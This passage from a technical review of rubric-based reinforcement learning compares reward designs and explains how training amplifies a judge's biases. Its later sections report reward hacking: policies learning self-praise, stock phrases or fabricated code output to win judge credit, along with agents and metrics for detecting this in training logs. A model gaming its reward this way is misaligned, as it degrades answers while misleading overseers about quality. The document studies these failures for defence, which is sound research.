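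The overall score has still produced better policies than the weighted sum in direct comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with identically worded criteria and varied only how they were combined. A different judge then scored the policies on general criteria that were not used in training and that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

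| Reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 36.7 |

The untrained model scored 54.1, so training with each of these rewards lowered the score, though by different amounts. With both the overall score and the grouped criteria, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself.

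*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, in which the judge compares answers on one criterion at a time. An overall comparison of two stories mixes a difference in originality with differences in coherence, style and everything else. By the paper's informal calculation, this shrinks the signal about one of K equally weighted criteria to about 1/K² of its strength, or a hundredth if there are ten. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins within its group, so the size of any score doesn't matter. The argument is reasonable for qualities that a judge can detect only by concentrating on them, but comparing every pair on every criterion takes many more judge calls.

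### Essential criteria as a gate

A gate sets the reward to zero, or withholds part of it, unless the answer meets certain criteria. For example, a software fix might have to pass its tests to get any reward. If stating the amount owed is a gate in the landlord example, letter D gets 0 instead of 0.36. But if the judge overlooks the amount in letter B, the gate lowers its reward from 1 to 0, whereas a weighted sum lowers it only to 0.64.

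*CARE* (2026) discourages gaming by setting the weighted score to zero if the answer violates any criterion written to catch a known trick. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, removes both the rubric credit and the credit for a correct final answer if a serious fault is confirmed.

Lv and colleagues compared gates with a softer method. Before training, a model marks which criteria in each rubric depend on others. If a prerequisite isn't met, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit when the link is weak, 20% when it is strong, and none when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite is met. The method also accounts for the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives a strongly linked prerequisite a 50% chance of being met, the dependent criterion keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, of its credit.

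One study trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of the three methods, using the same rubrics and the same judge, Qwen3-8B. A larger model then scored the trained models' answers on 500 HealthBench conversations, giving 56.7 for the weighted sum, 54.6 for hard gates and 62.9 for the softer method. In cases that people had labelled, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while the softer method kept 65%. In blind comparisons, people preferred the softer method's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

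Hard gates did worse than the weighted sum here, but grouped criteria did better than it in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Judge quality may explain part of the difference, since an 8-billion-parameter judge probably makes more false rejections, and each one does more harm with a hard gate. The tests also differed. Lv and colleagues scored answers on detailed rubrics for each case, which favour answers that cover a lot.

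Very strict gates also bring back the problem of ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged a whole rubric into one condition, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, so the policy learned nothing from them. A sensible design gates only the few criteria that a judge can mark reliably and that make an answer useless if it fails them.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* takes a milder approach and sorts criteria into three kinds. Required criteria make up the basic score, bonus criteria can only add to it, and penalty criteria can only lower it. The reward is still a sum, so a bonus can make up for a missed requirement unless the developers keep bonuses small.

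### Adding exact checks and length limits

Weng and colleagues averaged three scores to get the reward: the rubric score, an overall rating from a judge that doesn't see the rubric, and the share of small programs the answer passes. A model writes these programs to check word counts, required phrases and formatting. If a prompt has nothing a program can check, the reward uses only the first two scores. The overall rating counts for less as training goes on.

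They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on the same 13,000 prompts with different rewards. The table shows results from two of their tests. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions exactly, and WritingBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade longer pieces of writing.

| Reward | IFEval (exact checks) | WritingBench (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
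| Reward model trained on preferences | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric was no better than a simple overall rating at teaching the model to follow exact instructions, but it was 4.7 points better on writing. Adding programs then raised the IFEval score by 3.5 points, as expected, since they check the same kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. The reward model did almost as well as the full mixture on writing. It lowered the IFEval score by 1 point but raised the score on IFBench, another test of instruction following, by 4.5 points.

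Judging with a model slows training. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, each training step took 80% longer than with rules alone. Running the judge while the policy was still writing cut the extra time to 44%, and a faster judge cut it to 8%. These figures don't include the separate machines that ran the judge.

Exact scores can also be badly scaled. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of scoring a text by how closely it matches a reference. Answers with one mistake and answers with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly affects the ranking. The paper's method stretches each criterion's scores within the group before combining them.

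A length limit is the simplest check to add, but length is not always the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length, which made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria by only 1.1 points. The shorter answers were evidently still earning reward by meeting easy criteria.

### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known study of rubric training is *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues released in July 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, averaging 7.5 criteria each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps of GRPO on one machine with eight GPUs, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

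The researchers changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They compared five rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no rubric;
- a rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that also sees a reference answer;
- a weighted sum over the same four general criteria for every prompt;
- a weighted sum over the prompt's own rubric, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls;
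- one rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that has read the prompt's own rubric.

The last reward gave the best results overall. Compared with the rating without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 24 to about 31. The general criteria missed what each question required, so they did worse than the prompt-specific ones.

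The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence than the gain on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a program checks the chosen option against the answer key, and a model is used only when the program can't find the choice, so the gain measures correct answers. On HealthBench, the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the training reward. The policy trained with ratings alone had the same judge, which makes the comparison fairer, but it had not been trained to meet lists of criteria. As with RubricHub, the gain probably overstates the improvement in medical advice.

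Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum did worse than the overall rating because hand-set weights are brittle. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The formula requires pitfalls to describe good behaviour, but the rubric-writing model was instructed to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One printed example is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. If a pitfall worded like that had a weight of +0.9 in the sum, an answer that left out the risks would earn points. A judge giving one overall rating could infer that leaving them out was a fault.

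In a second experiment, the researchers tested where the rubric should come from. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, tested on 1,000 others, and used the overall rating for every rubric.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
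| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain rating raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Much of the benefit credited to rubrics can therefore come from the correct information that a reference answer puts into them. The model-written rubrics also matched the physicians', at least when the model could see a good answer. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and GPT-4o's rubrics gave the highest score.

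Other parts of the design mattered less than one might expect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls models write rarely apply.

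They also varied the size of the judge. The scores were low throughout, but the rubric helped the weakest judge most.

| Judge used in training | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Training with the 7B judge and a rubric produced a slightly better policy than training with GPT-4o-mini and no rubric. Gains of less than a point, such as those for the two middle judges, are too small to rely on.

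### Checklists against reward models

In the same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on everyday requests. Four small models of different abilities answered 130,000 real user instructions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways the answers could fail and turned these into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.

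The same large model scored each answer 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check the question exactly, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. The reward was the weighted average over all questions. In early trials, the policy learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a question with full weight to every checklist, asking whether the answer addresses the request without unnecessary material.

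The study trained its policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist question. DPO then made the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. All the answers came from the policy before training, so it had no chance to try new ways of fooling the judge as it learned. The study therefore supports using checklists to rank answers, but it provides less evidence about what happens when a policy trains against a checklist for a long time.

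The table compares the result with DPO training on pairs ranked by two leading reward models and by the same 72B judge without a checklist.

| Ranking method | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
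| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all five tests. The paper's title still overstates the result, because the Skywork model did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Those two tests use general requests, while the other three test whether an answer follows specific instructions, which is what a checklist records. The gain was 1.3 points on IFEval, the only test that uses exact checks throughout, and the larger gains came from tests that rely mainly on AI judges.

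Both reward models were better than the checklist at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On safety questions, Skywork picked the preferred answer 93.0% of the time and the checklist 71.4%. But policies trained with the reward models were worse at following instructions than those trained with the checklist, just as the more accurate probes on larger models had produced worse policies. Because the checklist did poorly on safety, developers need a separate reward for safety.

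Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight processors. Asking for five scores instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours with little loss on two of the instruction tests, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### Gains on tests with an answer key

Rubric training can improve results on questions that no rubric covers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues built rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. The judge could see supporting material that the model never saw. The trained model improved on two sets of maths problems and two versions of GPQA, none of which came from the documents.

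*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows a more direct comparison because it reports both kinds of test for policies trained with the ordinary weighted sum. It trains a separate policy for each subject and averages the scores over three runs.

| Test | Marked by | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | AI judge | 49.2 → 64.6 | 53.9 → 68.1 |
| HealthBench | AI judge | 26.1 → 31.9 | 31.4 → 36.4 |
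| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Answer key | 41.1 → 44.7 | 42.9 → 49.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Answer key | 65.2 → 62.6 | 69.0 → 68.9 |

Results on a single test vary quite a lot between runs, so the smaller changes may be chance. The science policies got more questions right, in line with what Gunjal and colleagues found. The medical policies met more of the HealthBench criteria but did no better on exam questions, which suggests that training changed what they put in an answer more than what they knew about medicine.

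## Why training magnifies a judge's mistakes

When a judge wrongly gives credit for a phrase such as "give an appropriate dose", training makes the phrase more common. How common it becomes depends on how much extra credit it earns and how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting model.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

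score = true quality + bias + noise

A biased judge consistently gives credit for a feature that adds nothing to an answer's quality, such as a confident tone, and a policy can learn to exploit that error. Noise in the judge's scores varies by chance from one answer to the next and mostly slows training.

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, at random. Good answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still favours good answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were wrong, so tolerance for wrong rewards depends on the model.

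### How a small bonus spreads

Like GRPO, many training methods penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model it started as. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The policy then maximises

average score − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule follows in three steps:

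1. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A gains the difference between their scores.
2. The same move increases the penalty by β times the difference between log(new/old) for A and log(new/old) for B.
3. At the best policy no such move helps, so the gain and the cost are equal for every pair of answers.

The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). When the penalty is weak, β is small, so even a modest difference in score greatly changes the answers' relative probabilities.

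Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers end with a flourish, such as a sentence praising the answer's thoroughness. These answers are otherwise as good as the rest, but the judge scores them 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the odds of a flourish, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(0.5/β).

| Strength of the penalty, β | Growth in the odds | Answers with the flourish after training |
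|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 times | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 times | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

The flourish doesn't improve quality in any of these rows, and it can spread even when it lowers quality. If it displaces useful content and so lowers true quality by 0.2, the net bonus is still 0.3, and at β = 0.1 the flourish spreads to 17% of answers.

The calculation assumes that the policy can give any answer any probability and that training continues until nothing more can be gained. Real runs usually stop before that, so the table shows where training would end up, not how quickly it gets there. Some GRPO runs have no drift penalty, and in those runs the length of the run and the limits on each update are mainly what limit how common the flourish becomes. The formula also multiplies the probability of a one-in-a-million habit like any other, but a run that samples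 a few hundred thousand answers may never sample it.

The flourish reaches 60% of answers at β = 0.1 only if the judge rewards it every time. If the judge rewards it only half the time, the average bonus falls to 0.25 and the flourish reaches 11% of answers. Modest improvements in a judge can therefore prevent a lot of gaming.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when any trait spreads, with agreement with a user's false belief as its example. Its β is the inverse of the β used here. Under a strong penalty, a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average, but a few very high scores can decide the outcome when the penalty is weak.

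Suppose ordinary answers all score 0.5, while answers with the trait score 0.4, except for one in twenty that scores 1. Answers with the trait then average 0.43, and at β = 0.5 the trait becomes rarer. At β = 0.1 its odds grow almost eightfold. A short or cautious trial run can therefore look safe when a longer one would not be. Shapira and colleagues also tested reward models and found that they often favoured agreement, and that this bias predicted which way the behaviour moved.

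### Quality rises, then falls

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models trained on preferences. As a cheap substitute for human labellers, the researchers used one fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against those proxies, and scored each policy with the original model.

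The proxy's score kept rising, while the original's rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the original's score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the drift and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b, so the original's score peaked higher and at a greater drift. More preference data also helped. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its score from the original peaked at almost the same drift.

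Gao and colleagues also show that noise can't be the whole explanation. If the proxy were true quality plus ordinary independent noise, true quality would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Since true quality fell, the proxies were probably wrong in some systematic way about the answers that training favoured.

In their experiments the drift penalty worked much like stopping early. It ended the climb sooner but didn't give better quality for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the penalty in theory in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They found that it works as intended if extreme overestimates are vanishingly rare, but if they are common enough, some policies can earn an unlimited reward while being no better than the starting model. This worst case doesn't arise with a rubric score that lies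 between 0 and 1, as most do, because the judge can overrate an answer by at most one point. Smaller overestimates can still cause trouble, as the flourish did by earning only half a point.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the humans. It found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the drift that developers allow. Allowing more drift therefore stops helping once K passes about log M, and collecting more data raises that limit very slowly. Raising M from 30,000 to 300,000, the largest number used, increases √(log M) by only about 11%. The law describes reward models fitted to comparisons, so it doesn't give the number of criteria a rubric needs.

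### Excellent answers and very good ones

Training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, so a judge's errors about the best answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the RubricBench team) gives a formula for this effect. The paper ranks the starting model's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assumes that the proxy, such as a judge's score, puts some of them in the wrong order. The table applies the formula to three proxies and shows the average true quality of the trained policy's answers, as a percentile of the starting model's answers. Before training, the average is 50.

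| Proxy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 66 | 81 | 90 | 98 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 30% | 65 | 81 | 90 | 98 |
| Reverses the order of the best 30% | 64 | 75 | 78 | 72 |

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from the judge's mistakes about the best answers. Its mistakes about bad answers hardly matter, because the trained policy rarely writes bad answers.

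The theorem assumes that the proxy's score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A judge that rewards flourishes violates this assumption. The theorem therefore explains what goes wrong when a rubric can't rank good answers, but it has little bearing on judges that reward irrelevant features, which is much of the problem with judges.

*Chasing the Tail* uses a remedy much like RubricHub's hardening stage. GPT-4.1 repeatedly compares the two best-scoring answers in a pool and adds criteria for whatever separates them. In one medical example, two answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

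The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B. On health prompts, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons when its rubrics came from the prompt alone and 34.4% when GPT-4.1 had refined them using four varied pairs of strong answers. With the refined rubrics, its HealthBench score also rose from 30.0 to 35.1, and its win rate in finance rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

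The longer runs are more relevant to over-optimisation. With first-draft rubrics, or rubrics refined on one pair, the win rate and benchmark scores peaked early and then dropped quickly. With the best rubrics, they stayed high for much longer before falling.

This is good evidence that better rubrics postpone the decline, but weaker evidence that they prevent it, because the decline still came. Counting ties as errors, the first-draft rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of the pairs of strong answers, and the refined rubrics on at most 49.2%. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, a deliberate choice to keep the standard constant. The win rates therefore measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences, and they wouldn't reveal a fault that GPT-4.1 shares with its rubrics.

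### CHERRL: adding a known bias

In ordinary rubric training, nobody knows the true quality of each answer or all of the judge's biases, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking began or what caused it. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues released CHERRL, a test environment that avoids this problem by adding a bias on purpose. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature, and the reward is the first judge's score plus 0.5 if that feature is present. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, researchers can watch the rubric score stall or fall while the total rises.

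The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers used two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine, and four biases:

- particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench;
- a warm tone, with blessings or reassuring closing phrases;
- self-praise, such as a final note claiming that the answer meets the user's needs;
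- a fixed format, with the whole answer in three parts.

Each run had one bias, and the policy hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were warm tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because answers to those prompts rarely have these features.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the point where the total reward had clearly separated from the rubric score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent date. One of the paper's tables lists the HealthBench run where hacking began at step 460 under word bias, but the detailed tables list it under self-praise. The table below follows the detailed tables.

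| Prompts | Bonus for | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Nothing | | | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Nothing | | | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
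| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The benchmark is IFBench for the first group and HealthBench for the second.

**How soon hacking begins.** Wang and colleagues compared how common a feature the judge favors was in answers that did the task well and in answers that didn't, over the first 60 training steps. They expressed this as an odds ratio, where 1 means no connection and a value below 1 means the feature goes with worse answers. The lower the ratio, the later hacking began. Their explanation is that a feature common in good answers spreads as training rewards those answers, while one common in poor answers is held back because those answers get lower rubric scores.

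The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the paper's follow-up weakens it. When the researchers repeated two settings with other bonus sizes, the word bias on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 in one run and started at step 133. The format bias on VerInstruct had a higher ratio, 0.95, but started later, at step 262. Measuring over 30 steps instead of 60 also changed one run's ratio from 0.91 to 0.78. Bonus size had a clearer effect, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made the word bias start at step 70 instead of step 133.

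The ratio also leaves out how often the policy produces the feature. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths. They could predict which loophole it would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each loophole by how often the judge accepted it. Frequency would also explain the lack of hacking in the two CHERRL settings where none occurred.

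Once hacking began, the favoured feature usually spread quickly. On HealthBench, the share of top answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the size of the bonus. But on VerInstruct, the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

The researchers suspected that the format was hard for the model to write, so they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the warm tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. This fits their explanation, though there was only one slow bias to explain.

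Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three biases left the VerInstruct policies worse at following instructions than the untrained model. The HealthBench policies trained with word or tone bonuses still finished slightly above the untrained model, but lost most of the gain from training without a bonus. Self-praise did the most damage in both cases, even though the policy learned it last.

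The problem could easily go unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also favor these habits.

The damage also depends on how the rewarded feature changes the rest of the response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes training on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and reasoned much as before, but when it was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 85.6% of answers were correct with an accurate checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

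### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to test an AI agent that reads training logs. The agent gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and total score at each step, but not the separate rubric score or the bonus, so it has roughly the same information as a developer with an ordinary judge.

The agent first compares early and late answers and guesses what has changed. It then counts how often the suspected habit appears at steps in between, narrows down when it became common, and reads high-scoring answers from that period. It reports that date with its evidence, or nothing if no suspicion holds up.

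The best version of the specialised agent used Qwen3.5-plus and cost about 5 cents a run. Its date was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs. In the sixth, the gradual format run, its date was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. Its errors totalled 120 steps across the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps on the same model and 269 to 420 on Anthropic's models. The specialised agent's procedure therefore seems to help, beyond the choice of model.

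Simpler monitors did much worse. They judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time, and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Letting them see the score didn't help. A polite closing line looks suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than what the change was. For example, it described the warm-tone habit as padding with comments about the answer. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking.

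### From injected biases to real ones

CHERRL can show cause and effect, which ordinary training can't, because its runs differ only in the bonus. The bonus must therefore explain most of the difference in what the policies learned. CHERRL also gives researchers a known point in training against which to test a monitor. A developer could add a known bonus to a small trial run and check whether the team's own monitoring detects it.

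The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often real judges' biases lead to hacking. An extra 0.5 points is a large bias, and the second judge looked for its feature in every answer. A real judge's preference for confident answers may be weaker, may apply only to some prompts, and is mixed with several other preferences. The exponential formula suggests that small differences in the size of a bias can have large effects, so one can't estimate the effect of a weaker bias by scaling down CHERRL's results in proportion.

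The rubric score in CHERRL is also not the same as true quality, because the first judge has whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B came with. Two of the researchers scored a small sample themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to track large changes, but a shared or subtle bias could still go unnoticed. Even without a bonus, training on HealthBench had the side effect of lowering the policy's score on a writing test from 4.5 to 4.1.

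Natural errors in a reward don't always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes natural errors in software tests, which come with a test suite already in use, from errors that researchers inject. *Checking the Checkers* reports a training run on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the policy didn't learn to produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps. AI judges are probably easier to exploit than those tests, because a stock phrase can earn credit on any prompt, while a program that wrongly passes one task's tests usually fails the next task's.

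## Diagnosing a run whose score rises while its answers get worse

Unlike CHERRL's researchers, a developer with an ordinary judge sees only the training reward, which rises both when the answers improve and when the policy exploits the judge's weak spots. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step way to tell these apart. The first step checks whether the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, and the second checks whether answers that do meet the rubric are any better.

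### The set-up

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and kept everything else the same.

To pick the judges, the researchers compared candidates with a panel of three leading models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The candidates and the panel graded the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject, and the panel's majority vote was the reference. The table shows some of the candidates.

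| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science | False rejection, medicine | False rejection, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
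| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each subject add up to 100%, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* measures false credit as a share of unmet criteria only, and by that measure GPT-4o-mini's rates must be higher than 10.3% and 19.8%. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy here, since GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as the 120B version and far better than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

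The panel did not affect the training reward. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics and formula. Any gap between their scores therefore comes from the judges.

The researchers also checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. Panel members had F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria, between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel isn't necessarily right.

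### Step one: false credit from the judge

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together for the whole run.

A lenient judge scores higher than the panel even before training starts, so a gap alone doesn't show that the policy is exploiting anything. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measure what training adds, using an *exploitation rate*:

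1. Find the criteria that the training judge marks met at this checkpoint but marked not met 25 steps earlier. These are the newly credited criteria.
2. Find which of them all three panel models mark not met.
3. Divide the weight of these rejected criteria by the weight of all the newly credited ones.

Here is an invented case, in which a user asks how to look after a sprained ankle.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who credit it |
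|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to rest the ankle | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Says how long to apply ice each time | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to get an X-ray | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Names two signs of a fracture | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Warns against running too soon | 2 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The whole panel rejects only the one about ice, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The criterion about fractures doesn't count as a false credit because one panel member accepted it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 70%. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because requiring a unanimous rejection can miss false credits.

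| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel said the policy had not done about two thirds of the things it appeared to have newly learned to do. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better when trained on the medical prompts with the same judge. For them, this share also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

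A rise in the rate matters more than its level, because the rate would be above zero even if the policy had learned nothing. A judge sometimes reverses its verdict on a borderline criterion when the answer has hardly changed, and these reversals count as new credits. The steady 15% to 28% under the strong judge may be partly this noise and partly mistakes by the panel. The rate can also climb because real improvements run out, which makes false credits a larger share of the new ones.

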